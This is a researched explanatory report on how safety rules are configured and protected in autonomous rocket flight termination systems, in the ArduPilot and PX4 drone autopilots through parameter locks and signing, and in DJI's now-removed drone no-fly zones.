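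A known error in CASS's first release shows why even a small edit made under schedule pressure needs these checks. If a rule used the same numerical table more than once, the first use gave the right result, but later uses could give invalid ones. An engineer who reused an existing table to save space could therefore have corrupted a destruct rule with an edit that looked harmless. Cherry and Russett advise users of that release to make duplicate tables instead. SLD 30 offers corrected code, but the user then has to recertify it, which gives companies a reason to keep using duplicate tables.

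### Whether somebody could forge the rules

As with the survey drone's settings, the CRC check on launch day catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes. Someone who moved the boundary could try different text in a harmless field, such as the mission's name, until the CRC matched. An ordinary computer could find a match in seconds, because a 16-bit CRC has only 65,536 possible values. CASS's other checks would not help much, because the moved boundary would still be well-formed.

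People and procedures have to protect the file against forgery. Custody means that only a short list of people can reach the file, the loading equipment and the termination unit, and that somebody records each access. Configuration control means that nobody changes the approved version without a recorded request and a fresh approval. The bit-for-bit comparison would expose a forged file even if its CRC matched, but only if the reference copy is genuine and the comparison happens after the last opportunity to tamper. If staff compare the files a week before launch and check only the CRC on the pad, someone could substitute a forged file with a matching CRC during that week, and the CRC check would not detect it.

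The division of work also places considerable trust in the launch company, whose Wrapper controls where the unit stores the Mission Data Load and how CASS accesses it. Access to the unit also depends on its maker. CAES's *Autonomous Flight Termination Unit (AFTU)* (2022), a manufacturer's brief, advertises a configuration interface with remote read and write access. This is useful when the rocket is on the pad with explosives aboard, but it also means that an intruder might not need physical access to the rocket. The range therefore has to know which cables and computers lead to that interface and when staff disconnect them.

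RCC 319-25 goes somewhat beyond a basic CRC check. The system must allow people to verify its software, firmware and configuration data remotely, and the accompanying text calls for "high-integrity data verification algorithms". That text is a recommended solution, which becomes binding once the range has tailored it to a particular vehicle. The clause does not name an algorithm or mention digital signatures or secret keys, so a long checksum might count as high-integrity and still not stop a forger. During tailoring, a range could require signatures and make that requirement enforceable in the contract.

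The 2025 edition also removed a requirement that the system be able to output its software and firmware remotely. Verification is still required, but a range may now have to negotiate for the ability to read back everything in the unit and compare it with its own copy. Federal rules leave much of this to the same standard. An FAA circular on flight safety systems in the Federal Register (2025) does not cover the software on such units, which it says is typically managed under an appendix to the 2019 edition of RCC 319.

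A digital signature would let the unit itself reject a forged file just before launch, without relying on a comparison people made earlier. People would still have to guard the signing key.

### Flights that ended early

The first Kairos rocket, built by the Japanese company Space One, is the clearest example of a safety rule destroying a rocket whose equipment had no fault. It blew up about five seconds after lift-off in March 2024. Space One reported that the solid-fuel first stage had produced slightly less thrust than predicted, so the rocket's speed fell below the lower limit in its safety settings and the autonomous system destroyed it as programmed. More Monte Carlo runs would not have caught the mistake if they had used the same thrust prediction. The second Kairos, in December 2024, left its planned path after a steering fault in the first-stage nozzle, and this time the system was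 right to destroy it.

On SpaceX's first full Starship flight, on 20 April 2023, the failure came after the destruct command. The rocket lost engines, began to tumble and broke its flight rules. According to SpaceX, the autonomous system issued the command and all the detonators fired, but the rocket held together for roughly 40 seconds, much longer than expected. The rules had worked, but the charges had not opened the tanks quickly enough. In the invented example, 40 more seconds of sideways thrust would carry the impact point about 78 kilometres past the boundary, well inland. A bench test of the software cannot reveal this kind of fault because it does not include firing the charges on a full-sized rocket.

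SpaceX strengthened and requalified the system before the second flight, on 18 November 2023. On that flight, a propellant leak and fires led to a loss of communication between the upper stage's computers, causing its engines to shut down early. SpaceX reported that the autonomous system then detected a mission rule violation and destroyed the stage.

These accounts come from the companies themselves and are too few to yield a failure rate. But they suggest that validating the Mission Data Load covers only part of the risk, since one rocket was lost to a bad prediction and another stayed intact after its destruct charges fired.

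### The argument over removing the human

Speed is the most obvious reason to automate. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* puts the time ground staff need to abort a flight at three to five seconds, including about two and a half for the decision. In the example, the impact point would move 6 to 10 kilometres in that time, and five seconds is longer than the rule allows. A range can compensate for the delay by drawing its boundaries further from the coast, but it will destroy some rockets that might have recovered. Faster software lets the range protect the same town with a boundary closer to the coast.

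Staffing probably mattered more to the Space Force. Brigadier General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the Florida range's launch unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the range has to use or staff about 16 of its systems for a launch with a radio destruct system, compared with about five for an autonomous one (*Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*). These are estimates by an officer who was promoting the change, but it is easy to believe that autonomous launches need fewer systems, because a rocket that tracks itself has less need of radars and radio transmitters along its route. A range with fewer systems to prepare can also get ready for the next launch sooner.

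An autonomous system does not depend on a ground link, so it can keep assessing the flight when contact with the ground is lost. In May 2017, range officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket, which was flying normally, after they lost its tracking data. Rocket Lab traced the loss of data to a contractor's wrongly configured ground equipment. Some radio systems also terminate the flight automatically if they receive no signal on the command link for too long, so a broken transmitter can lead to the loss of a rocket.

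The argument against autonomous termination is that the rules or the code may be wrong. An officer who sees a rocket climbing steadily just outside a limit may hesitate, check another screen and let it continue. The first Kairos flight had no officer to make that check, though five seconds would have left little time for one. RCC 319-25 also requires radio systems on liquid-fuelled rockets to let an official shut down the engines before destroying the vehicle, and a shutdown may be the gentler option. An autonomous system can shut down the engines first only if its designers built in the command and the rule writers foresaw the situation.

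Certified code has also contained mistakes. Besides the table error, CASS's first release could produce a longitude outside the usual range of −180 to +180 degrees when a predicted fall crossed the 180-degree meridian in the Pacific. A rule that compared this number with a boundary could then go wrong, although the position was correct. The first release's method for moving gates (lines on the map that trigger a rule when the rocket crosses them) had vulnerabilities, and SLD 30 dropped it from the second. Corrected versions of the second and third releases were certified in May and June 2026. The third has 28,632 lines of code, more than twice as many as the first. The extra code improves predictions but also leaves more places for new errors.

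Two redundant units running the same faulty program will make the same mistake, so the Range Commanders Council requires that redundant systems have no credible software fault in common. It accepts a separate circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working. This circuit is a reasonable guard against a frozen computer, but it does not protect against one that is running normally with the wrong boundary.

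A missed termination endangers the public, while a wrongful one usually destroys the company's rocket and its customer's satellite. For fail-safe circuits, the Range Commanders Council allows accidental terminations if the company accepts the risk to its mission and shows that the public remains protected. That seems fair for cargo, but a wrongful termination can kill astronauts, and even a correct one has to leave time for the crew capsule to escape. Crewed launches therefore need a different wait from satellite launches, and perhaps a different boundary.

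Keeping both systems would answer part of the objection, and RCC 319-25 permits this by allowing an autonomous unit to supplement the radio command instead of replacing it. The range would then keep its slower backup, but also much of the staff and equipment that the 2019 memo was meant to cut. SLD 30 still requires launch companies to provide displays for its safety staff on launch day. Those staff can stop the countdown if the loaded file fails its check, but they can only monitor the rocket after lift-off if it flies under an autonomous system alone.

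## Locked settings in open-source drone autopilots

The owner of a small drone that runs open-source software can change almost any setting, even in flight, whereas nobody can change the rules file a rocket carries after launch. A drone manufacturer that wants to prevent owners from changing settings has to add a lock.

ArduPilot and PX4 are two widely used open-source autopilots. Each is a program that reads the sensors and drives the motors, and runs on a circuit board inside the vehicle. Anyone may read and alter the source code and build their own version. Companies also put both autopilots into drones they sell, and most of the locks exist for those companies.

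### Behaviour stored as named numbers

Both autopilots store their settings as named values called parameters. PX4's *Parameters & Configurations* describes a flat table of whole numbers and decimals, each with a name of at most 16 characters. A sample printout shows a total of 723 parameters. MC_PITCH_P, for example, sets how strongly a multicopter corrects its pitch. The default is 6.5, and the stated range is 0 to 10.

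Some parameters are part of the vehicle configuration, such as the number of cells in the battery. Others set how the drone responds when a safety rule is triggered. For example, COM_LOW_BAT_ACT sets what a PX4 drone does when its battery runs low. According to PX4's release notes for version 1.18, a drone with this parameter set to 3 turns for home when the remaining flight time is only just enough to get there. With any other value, it only warns the operator at that point.

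PX4 defines a parameter's minimum and maximum as "sane" values, which the user can override, so the stated range is not a safety rule. Parameters can also change at any time, so PX4 tells programmers to keep reading the current value. Without a lock, a speed limit can therefore change during a flight.

The effect of a parameter value also depends on the version of the firmware, the software installed on the board. In PX4 1.17, setting COM_PARACHUTE to 1 stopped the drone from arming (switching on its motors for flight) if the parachute was missing or unhealthy. In 1.18, the same value only produces a warning, and the upgrade does not change the stored value. Locking the parameter at 1 would therefore not keep this protection after the upgrade.

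### Loading a drone from a ground station

The operator prepares the drone with a ground station, a program such as Mission Planner or QGroundControl that runs on a laptop or tablet. The program exchanges messages with the autopilot by radio or cable in the MAVLink format.

The operator can set parameters by typing in single values or loading a saved file. The menu described in PX4's *Finding/Updating Parameters* can also reset them to the firmware's defaults or to the defaults for that type of airframe. PX4's console has two commands for loading a file. One resets all parameters first, so any missing from the file return to their defaults. The other merges the file with the current settings, which suits a file that contains only calibration data.

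Loading a saved parameter file does not always restore the drone's settings correctly. QGroundControl sets each parameter by name, so if PX4 has renamed a parameter since the operator saved the file, the saved value has no effect. QGroundControl 5.1.5 and earlier also misread one kind of value from PX4 1.17 files, so a reversed control channel is no longer reversed and the drone could respond to a stick in the wrong direction. PX4 supplies a conversion tool and tells operators to check every channel after loading such a file.

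The operator draws the geofence and the mission plan on a map. The ground station sends the number of items in the plan, and the autopilot requests them one by one, then accepts or rejects the whole plan. If a geofence fails to load, PX4 1.18 clears it and reports the failure, whereas earlier versions could leave a partly loaded fence active. The drone then has no fence, but this is probably safer than a fence with a missing side that the operator believes is complete.

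PX4's notes on its next version describe a second boundary at a set margin inside the first. The drone could, for example, hover at the inner boundary and end the flight only if it went on to cross the outer one. PX4 would reject a mission that went outside the inner boundary.

The fence and the mission are sent separately from the parameters, so locking the parameters does not lock the fence or the mission. A manufacturer can lock the margin between the two boundaries, but the operator still draws the fence. This usually suits both, since each site needs a different fence.

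### Which locks exist

The two projects document several locks, and not all of them are in a stable release.

| Lock | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot lockdown script | Parameter changes from a ground station, mainly accidental ones | Available to download |
| ArduPilot read-only marks | Parameters that the manufacturer marks in the built-in defaults | Documented as current, but a tool for adding the marks went in version 4.5 |
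| ArduPilot signed firmware | Which firmware the board will start | Available |
| PX4 read-only list | Parameter changes from ground stations, the console, files and PX4's own code | In the documentation for the development version; absent from the 1.18 release notes |
| PX4 signed firmware | Which firmware the board will start | Documented with examples for a few boards; support for firmware in several signed parts is due in version 2.0 |

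Version 1.18 is PX4's current stable release. A company that builds on it should check that its copy of the code includes the read-only list before promising the feature to customers.

### ArduPilot's script and its read-only marks

The lockdown script is a small program that runs alongside the autopilot. When a ground station requests a parameter change, the script checks the parameter's name against an allow-list and blocks the change if the name isn't there. The supplied list includes BATT_ARM_MAH, the battery charge the drone needs before it can arm. The manufacturer or owner can edit the list.

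ArduPilot's *Parameter Lockdown* describes a script meant to prevent accidental parameter changes and warns that it is "not an iron clad security feature". The script needs a board with a fast processor and enough memory. In the last installation step, the installer tries to change a parameter and confirms that its value stays the same.

A manufacturer that builds its own version of ArduPilot includes a file of default values, and can write @READONLY after any value that users should not change. Users can still change parameters without the mark. Some boards allow only 1,024 bytes for the file, which also has to hold the manufacturer's ordinary defaults. ArduPilot's sample line, which locks one roll-control setting, takes 30 bytes with its line ending, so about 34 lines of that length would fill the file.

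It is unclear whether the marks still work. ArduPilot's *APJ Tools for Custom Parameter Defaults* describes a tool that added marked defaults to ready-made firmware, but notes that ArduPilot removed this capability in version 4.5. ArduPilot's *OEM Customization*, a guide for manufacturers, repeats the note. In the forum thread *How to enforce “read-only” to parameters with Secure Firmware + OEM Customization?*, a developer working with version 4.6 who had read both concluded that the marks were no longer an option. But ArduPilot's lockdown instructions and its overview of protections, *Security*, still recommend them.

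Most likely, ArduPilot withdrew the tool and kept the marks for manufacturers who build their own firmware. The forum reply doesn't confirm this, because it recommends the script instead. A manufacturer can check whether a marked parameter is locked by trying to change it on the exact version it intends to ship.

### PX4's list and the moment it takes effect

A company using PX4 lists parameters in a file for its particular board. In "block" mode, only the listed parameters are read-only. In "allow" mode, only the listed parameters stay writable. The build process copies the list into the firmware and fails if a listed parameter does not exist.

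When the drone powers up, its start-up scripts set the parameters for that board and airframe, including those on the read-only list. The scripts then run a lock command, after which PX4 rejects changes to read-only parameters from ground stations, the console and its own modules. The lock has to come last because the scripts could not otherwise set the values it protects. If a script sets one of these parameters incorrectly, the wrong value is locked too.

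PX4 returns an error when an operator tries to change a single locked parameter. If the operator loads a whole file or resets all parameters, PX4 skips the locked ones without warning. For example, if the company has locked the speed limit and an operator loads a file with a lower limit for a crowded site, the drone keeps the higher limit. The operator has to read the value back to notice.

Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, lets users change some settings and locks others, according to its *Supported MAVLink Parameters*. Users can choose a compass calibration method, but the action the drone takes when it loses its data link is read-only and listed as 2, which means return. A customer inspecting the underside of a bridge might prefer the drone to hover until the link comes back, but cannot change this setting.

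### One configuration under "block" and "allow"

Suppose a company sells the quarry drone with PX4 and wants to lock three parameters that affect safety and leave two open for maintenance. It forgets one parameter from each group, so the block-list contains only BAT1_N_CELLS and COM_LOW_BAT_ACT, and the allow-list contains only SDLOG_MAX_SIZE.

| Parameter | What it sets | Intention | Result under "block" | Result under "allow" |
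|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT1_N_CELLS | Number of battery cells | Lock | Locked | Locked |
| COM_LOW_BAT_ACT | Response to a low battery | Lock | Locked | Locked |
| COM_PARACHUTE | Response to a missing parachute | Lock, but forgotten | **Writable** | Locked |
| SDLOG_MAX_SIZE | Largest size of a log file | Leave open | Writable | Writable |
| CAL_MAG0_PRIO | Priority of the first compass | Leave open, but forgotten | Writable | **Locked** |

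Under "block", the parachute setting stays unlocked and nobody notices, because the drone flies normally until someone changes the value, perhaps to silence an annoying warning. Under "allow", a technician who tries to switch off a faulty compass gets an error and rings the company, so the mistake wastes an afternoon but the company learns of it.

The more safety settings there are, the more likely a block-list is to miss one. If 40 parameters matter for safety and the author has an independent 2 per cent chance of overlooking each, the chance that the list misses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. An allow-list leaves a safety setting open only if the author adds it by mistake.

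That mistake is more likely on a longer list, and allow-lists tend to be long. PX4 stores calibration values as parameters, and its lock also applies to its own modules, so leaving these values off the list may stop the drone from saving a new calibration. After a few complaints from technicians, an impatient list author may add whole groups of parameters without checking each one.

Updates are another reason to prefer "allow". Version 1.18 added COM_GNSSLOSS_ACT, which sets the response when too few satellite receivers have a usable position. A block-list from the year before would leave it writable, while an old allow-list would lock it automatically. Renamed parameters cause less trouble in either mode, because a list that still contains an old name makes the build fail, and the author then has to review it. For example, version 1.18 also replaced COM_RC_OVERRIDE, which governed when a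 pilot's sticks take over from the autopilot.

For a finished product, an allow-list seems the better choice, provided somebody tests every maintenance job before release. A short block-list is more practical for a kit that buyers will fit with their own sensors and motors.

### Signing the messages

A parameter lock applies no matter who sends the change. Message signing checks whether a command came from an approved ground station. The drone and the ground station share a 32-byte secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a signature for each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy to check the signature. Each message also carries a timestamp, so the drone can reject a recording of an old command.

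In MAVLink message signing, unlike firmware signing, every party holds the same secret key. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* tells operators to put the key on all the ground stations and companion computers that communicate with the vehicle. A companion computer is a second computer on board, which might run a language model that sends commands to the autopilot. The autopilot then authenticates that computer's messages in the same way as the flight manager's. The signature does not record who sent a message or what that person may change, so a trainee using a laptop that holds the key can alter any parameter the manufacturer left open.

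Once a PX4 1.18 drone has a key, it requires signatures on all links, including USB, except for aircraft traffic reports on links set aside for traffic receivers. ArduPilot's signing protects telemetry links that use MAVLink 2. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* specifies that it does not apply to USB, so an ArduPilot operator also has to control who can plug in a USB cable.

PX4 recently changed its message-signing scheme. It used to accept a new key only over USB, and a parameter determined which links needed signatures. The earlier version of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* pointed out that an attacker would therefore need physical access to change the key. Version 1.18 follows the MAVLink standard, so more ground stations can use signing, and it accepts a key over any link. To replace an active key, the sender must sign the request with the current one. Setting the first key is therefore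 more sensitive, and PX4 advises operators to do it over a trusted connection before using the drone on an untrusted link.

PX4 also rejects key changes while the drone is armed, according to the current edition of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. This prevents an intruder from replacing the key in flight, but also prevents an operator from doing so after discovering that a laptop holding the key is missing.

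Signing is optional in ArduPilot, but it matters because the project trusts ground stations by default. The project reminds users that a ground station "can disarm your vehicle mid-air". Security testers most often report changing parameters in a simulator until the vehicle crashes. The project generally does not count this as a security fault, since a trusted ground station is supposed to have that power.

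### Who holds the signing key

PX4's read-only list and ArduPilot's read-only marks are both part of the firmware, so an owner who can install another version can change which settings are locked. When ArduPilot described the marks, it acknowledged that they restrict users only while the manufacturer's firmware is installed. The code is public, so anyone with the necessary skill can build a version without the locks.

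Secure boot closes this gap by starting only firmware that a key holder has signed. Only those who hold the key can then remove the parameter lock, whether that is the manufacturer alone or also a contractor with a copy.

PX4's signature covers the program but not the saved parameter values, so a manufacturer that wants fixed settings needs both the lock and the signature. Both protect only the board they are on, so someone could avoid them by fitting a different board.

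A drone may accept firmware signed by someone the buyer doesn't expect. PX4's example uses a test key that the project publishes with its source code, so anyone can sign firmware that the example accepts. PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* tells companies to replace the key before real use. ArduPilot normally lets a company install up to two keys of its own. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* adds that the project also has a private key, which a selected senior developer can use to rescue a partner in an emergency. This key could help a company that loses its own, but it also lets someone outside the company approve firmware for its drones.

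A locked board still won't run ordinary ArduPilot downloads. In *Understanding the expected behaviour after secure firmware*, a forum user reports installing a signed bootloader, the small program that starts the firmware, with three ArduPilot keys beside the user's own. Firmware loaded in the normal way then failed to start. The reply confirms that this is intended.

Losing a private key can be as serious as having it stolen. PX4 warns that a company that loses its key can no longer sign firmware for the drones that depend on that key, and will need special equipment to recover each board. Until its board is recovered, a drone cannot receive a safety fix.

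### Manufacturers, auditors and owners

Manufacturers argue that they tested one configuration and may be blamed for accidents in another. According to PX4, they want signed firmware for safety, brand integrity and regulatory compliance, and to keep unauthorised software off their hardware. Only some of these reasons concern the public. A company can use the same lock to keep a drone within tested limits or to stop customers from using a competitor's software.

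Pressure to lock settings also comes from regulators. The developer who asked about read-only marks was seeking certification in India, where auditors reportedly wanted evidence of "firmware tamper avoidance" and an authentication procedure for changing flight parameters. The developer hoped to lock the maximum tilt angle and similar settings in normal use, and to let authorised technicians change them in a service mode. The person who replied suggested building this into the lockdown script and, as evidence, showing that the drone accepts correctly signed commands and rejects unsigned or wrongly signed ones.

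Another forum user, in *Firmware code checksum, parameter checksum, and RSA firmware signing support*, says that Indian certification requires separate checksums for the program and the parameters. Separate checksums make sense because every drone of one model can run the same program, while calibrating a drone's compass changes the parameters of that drone alone. The user also asks ArduPilot to support another type of signature, which is so far only a request. Both threads give applicants' accounts of the rules, which may differ from the regulator's.

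Owners have practical objections to locked settings. PX4's sample block-list includes the number of battery cells, which stops a customer from entering the wrong number and making the drone misjudge its remaining charge. But if the original battery goes out of production and a repairer fits one with more cells, the lock keeps the old, now incorrect number in place and makes the drone less safe. The only remedy is new firmware from a company that may have closed.

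Researchers need to change settings to test them. PX4 has a parameter that lets testers simulate a sensor failure, and its next version extends this from simulators to real drones. A university team could use it to check whether a drone lands safely without satellite positioning. A manufacturer has good reason to lock the same parameter on a drone that will fly over a street. Separate test units with unlocked settings would meet both needs, if the manufacturer is willing to supply them.

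The ArduPilot project argues that open-source software can be secure, because being able to read the code is different from being able to change it on somebody else's vehicle. It also says that security measures should respect users' needs and their rights under its licence, version 3 of the GNU General Public License. For consumer products, that licence normally requires the seller to supply whatever a buyer needs to install a modified version, including keys. A company that sells ArduPilot drones to hobbyists and keeps the only signing key may therefore break the licence. This requirement may not apply to an industrial survey drone, and PX4's more permissive BSD licence does not include it.

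The case for a lock is strongest where other people bear the risk, as with the response to a missing parachute or manufacturer-set no-fly zones, and weaker where a setting mainly affects the quality of the owner's photographs. Many cases in between would suit a lock that let owners tighten a limit but not loosen it. PX4's list does not support this, because each parameter is either writable or read-only. A customised ArduPilot script could compare the new value with the old one, but its author would still have to decide which direction is safer. For the height at which a drone flies home, that depends on whether the site has tall trees or low-flying helicopters.

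## DJI's no-fly zones and who could unlock them

ArduPilot and PX4 leave the geofence to the operator. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone manufacturer, set its own boundaries around airports, power plants and other sensitive places, and built its drones not to fly inside them without the company's permission. It introduced these no-fly zones in 2013 and replaced them with warnings on most of its drones in the United States on 13 January 2025.

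DJI had no legal duty to block flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers", a spokesperson told The Verge, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). The agency gave the same answer in Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*, adding that operators must obtain airspace authorisation where required. DJI could therefore set and withdraw this safety rule for other people's flights on its own initiative.

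### How the zones worked

DJI's GEO system used the drone's satellite position and a map of zones. In a warning zone, the pilot saw an alert in the flight app and could carry on. Restricted Zones, commonly known as No-Fly Zones, were stricter. Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones* lists airports, power plants and government buildings such as the White House among the places GEO covered, along with temporary restrictions for emergencies such as wildfires.

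The drone dealer Heliguy explains in *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions* that, depending on the place, the software either prevented the drone from flying or limited its flight until the operator unlocked the area. A pilot who set up inside a blocked area could not take off.

The zones did not always match the law. Around airports, DJI's GEO system followed a layout from Annex 14, an international standard for airports, which sometimes differed from the FAA's map. In Europe, the private company Altitude Angel supplied the data for a later version, GEO 2.0, which covered 32 countries, according to DJI's *Europe’s drone community receives first harmonised drone rulebook*. The Polish technology site benchmark.pl reports in *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* that the result was that drones could refuse to take off even when their pilots were outside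 every official zone.

### Applying for an unlock

A pilot who wanted to fly near an American airport needed two permissions. The FAA gave the first, often immediately, through an automated service called LAANC. The pilot then had to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for staff to review the application. The drone would not take off until the licence arrived, even though the flight was already legal.

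DJI describes these steps but doesn't list the terms of a licence, so the example here is invented. Suppose the surveying company wants to map a quarry beside an airfield on Tuesday morning. A narrow licence would specify the flight manager's account, the drone's serial number, the outline of the quarry and the hours from 9 to 12. The drone would lift the block only if all four matched.

The serial number prevents the company from unlocking its whole fleet with one licence, and the hours prevent the unlock from outlasting the FAA's approval. If the quarry had no internet connection, the flight manager would have to load the licence before leaving the office. DJI would also have to decide what happens if the survey overruns and the licence expires in mid-air, since an immediate landing might put the drone on a runway.

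An unlock never made a flight legal. A pilot with DJI's licence and no FAA approval could take off and break the law.

Police and fire services had their own route to official permission, the FAA's Special Government Interest waiver. A department has to call the FAA to get the waiver, which lets public safety bodies fly emergency missions in restricted areas (DroneXL, 2024). DJI's own review was a separate obstacle, and the company now says that delays were "simply unacceptable" for agencies doing lifesaving work.

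### From blocks to warnings

DJI made the change in Europe first. DJI (2024) announced on 4 January 2024 that it would start using zone data from national aviation authorities in Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, France, Lithuania, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. DJI (2025) then extended the change to the United States and said that the remaining EU countries would get it the same month.

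In the United States, FAA data replaced DJI's map, and Restricted Zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots flying near controlled airspace see an alert they can dismiss. Operators had to connect the flight app to the internet and press "Update" to receive the new data, so for a time two identical drones could behave differently at the same boundary.

| Power | United States, before the change | United States, after the change |
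|---|---|---|
| Draw the zones in the app | DJI | FAA |
| Make a flight in controlled airspace legal | FAA | FAA |
| Block a flight in a former Restricted Zone | DJI | Nobody, through this system |
| Lift the block | DJI, after an application | No block to lift |
| Fly on after a warning | Operator, in warning zones | Operator, in former Restricted Zones too |
| Give police emergency access | FAA, then DJI | FAA |

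DJI still writes the software, so it could restore the blocks in a later update. Owners would probably find it hard to restore or remove blocks themselves. DJI (2026) reports that the American firm OnDefend tested the security of two models for five months and failed in every attempt to jailbreak the controls or modify the firmware. DJI authorised the test and published the results, though OnDefend bought the consumer drones from shops without telling the company.

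### What European law requires

European law requires certain drones to warn the pilot about restricted airspace, but does not require them to stop. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) calls this function geo-awareness and defines it as using data from member states to detect a possible breach of airspace limits and alert the pilot.

The regulation sorts drones into classes. A class C1 drone, which must weigh less than 900 grams or hit a person's head with less than 80 joules of energy, needs three things:

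- a way to load and update the zone data without damaging it;
- an alert when the drone may be about to breach a limit;
- a warning when its positioning is too poor for the function to work.

The next clause of the regulation applies only if a drone also has a function that keeps it out of certain airspace. That function must not interfere with safe flight, and the pilot must receive clear information when it prevents entry. The technical standard for these requirements, which iTeh's *Aerospace series* summarises, calls geofencing "optional". A table in Transport Malta's *EASA DRONE REGULATIONS* shows geo-awareness as compulsory for classes C1, C2 and C3, but not for C0, the class for drones under 250 grams.

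The same regulation is stricter about height than about zones. A C1 drone must either be unable to climb more than 120 metres above its take-off point or carry a system that limits its height to 120 metres or to a value the pilot selects. This is probably because a manufacturer can build in a height limit once, while zones change and may apply only at certain hours or altitudes. A drone with an outdated map could block a legal flight or miss a new restriction.

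These rules also forbid software updates that affect a product's compliance after it is sold. DJI could remove its blocks in Europe because they were optional, but an update that removed the alert from a C1 drone would break the law.

Since January 2026, DJI's class-labelled drones have relied only on official zone data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says each member state is responsible for defining the zones. Operators still have to check them. Centrum.cz's *Zelená na mapě DJI neznamená povolený let* warns Czech pilots that a flight may be illegal even if DJI's app shows no restriction, and directs them to the official DroneMap, where they can check the planned place, time and height.

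### Careless pilots and delayed rescuers

The case for a block is that it stops people who don't know they are doing anything wrong. A new drone owner near an airport may never have heard of controlled airspace, and may dismiss an alert like any other phone notification. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was among the critics of the change.

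A block does much less against a determined intruder, who can buy or build a drone without one.

DJI replies that aviation authorities now have better tools than they did in 2013, especially Remote ID, a radio signal that works like a number plate and helps them find the pilot. But Remote ID helps after a drone has entered the airspace, whereas a block acts beforehand. IDGA's *DJI Removes Key Flight Restriction Solution in US* also points out that not all drones have to carry Remote ID, particularly models under 250 grams. In Europe, drones of that weight in class C0 are also exempt from the geo-awareness requirement, though they are cheap and attractive to beginners.

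DJI's other main argument is that the operator is responsible for the flight and should control it. The company says GEO was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That description fits the warning zones but is hard to reconcile with the No-Fly Zones, where a pilot with FAA approval still had to wait for DJI's licence.

How much a block is worth depends on how many people obey a warning. Let *c* be the number of careless pilots who reach a boundary in a month, *w* the share who turn back when warned, and *H* the average harm when one flies on. Let *a* be the number of authorised flights that a block delays, and *D* the average cost of a delay. If the block stops every careless flight, it does more good than a warning when

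*c*(1 − *w*)*H* > *aD*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 900 careless pilots reach the boundary of a no-fly zone and 95 per cent heed the warning. The other 45 fly on and cause 50 units of harm each, or 2,250 in total. The block would prevent that harm but delay 90 authorised flights. If 89 of those delays cause 1 unit of harm each and the last, which holds up a search for a missing child, causes 10,000, the total is 10,089 and the warning is the better choice. If the police can unlock their drones in advance, the harm from delays falls to 89 and the block is much better.

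The example suggests that the complaint about emergency users is mostly about the unlocking process. DJI could have given police forces standing licences, or accepted an FAA approval as an automatic unlock. It could also have fixed the mismatch between maps by loading the FAA's zones. DJI could have addressed both objections without replacing blocks with warnings.

A harder objection to answer is that a pilot approved by the FAA should not also need approval from the private company that sold the drone. If the company refuses, the pilot may have no public body to appeal to. An official map would only partly solve this problem, because DJI would still decide how strictly to apply each zone and whom to exempt.

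Critics also doubted DJI's motives. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that the announcement came ten days after the Department of Commerce took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denies any political motive and says it had planned the American update months earlier but delayed it to make sure it worked. DJI had already made the change in Europe, which supports its account.

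### Whether the change made flying more dangerous

DJI says that the European change brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it gives no figures and doesn't say what it counted, if anything, so readers can't tell whether the change was safe or DJI didn't examine its effects.

On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft, damaging it and temporarily grounding it. People also linked this collision to DJI's change, but DJI did not make the change in the United States until four days later, so it cannot have been the cause. The collision does not show that the old blocks failed either. AOPA reports that the aircraft's path appears to have stayed clear of the temporary flight restrictions in force that day, in which case a geofence around them might have made no difference.

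Neither DJI's assurance nor the Los Angeles collision can settle whether removing the blocks led to more incidents, and a count of incidents before and after the change could mislead because the number of drones is growing. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) reports more than two million registered operators in the EU by the end of 2024, about 20 per cent more than a year earlier. If airspace breaches rose from 1,000 to 1,150 over such a year, the total would be 15 per cent higher but the rate per operator would be about 4 per cent lower. In the United States, a comparison would also have to separate the effect of removing the blocks from that of Remote ID, which took effect less than a year earlier, in early 2024. A better study would compare DJI drones that had received the update with those that had not, over the same weeks and near the same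 airports.

### Proposals to make blocks compulsory

DJI once chose to impose no-fly zones, and some politicians want to make them mandatory. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Self, 2025), proposed in the US House of Representatives, would require every DJI drone to carry technology that keeps it away from military installations. The Secretary of Defense could set the distance, and DJI would have to enforce it. The text names only DJI, so the requirement would not cover an identical drone from another manufacturer.

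The FAA has taken a different approach by proposing two tiers of restriction for drones over fixed sites, according to DroneXL. Such restrictions limit where pilots may fly, but a drone needs an additional function to enforce those limits itself.

The European Commission's plan of February 2026 comes closer to reviving the block. The Commission intends to assess the technical conditions for future geofencing that could keep "compliant drones from unintentionally entering sensitive or high-risk areas". It may also extend geo-awareness to all drones above 100 grams, which would close much of the gap for light models. DroneLife (2026) reported that the Commission would produce a package of drone security reforms by the third quarter of the year. In September, Outlook India's *EU Commission Chief Von der Leyen Calls For Joint Counter-Drone Response* still listed a package on identification and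 registration among the plan's proposals.

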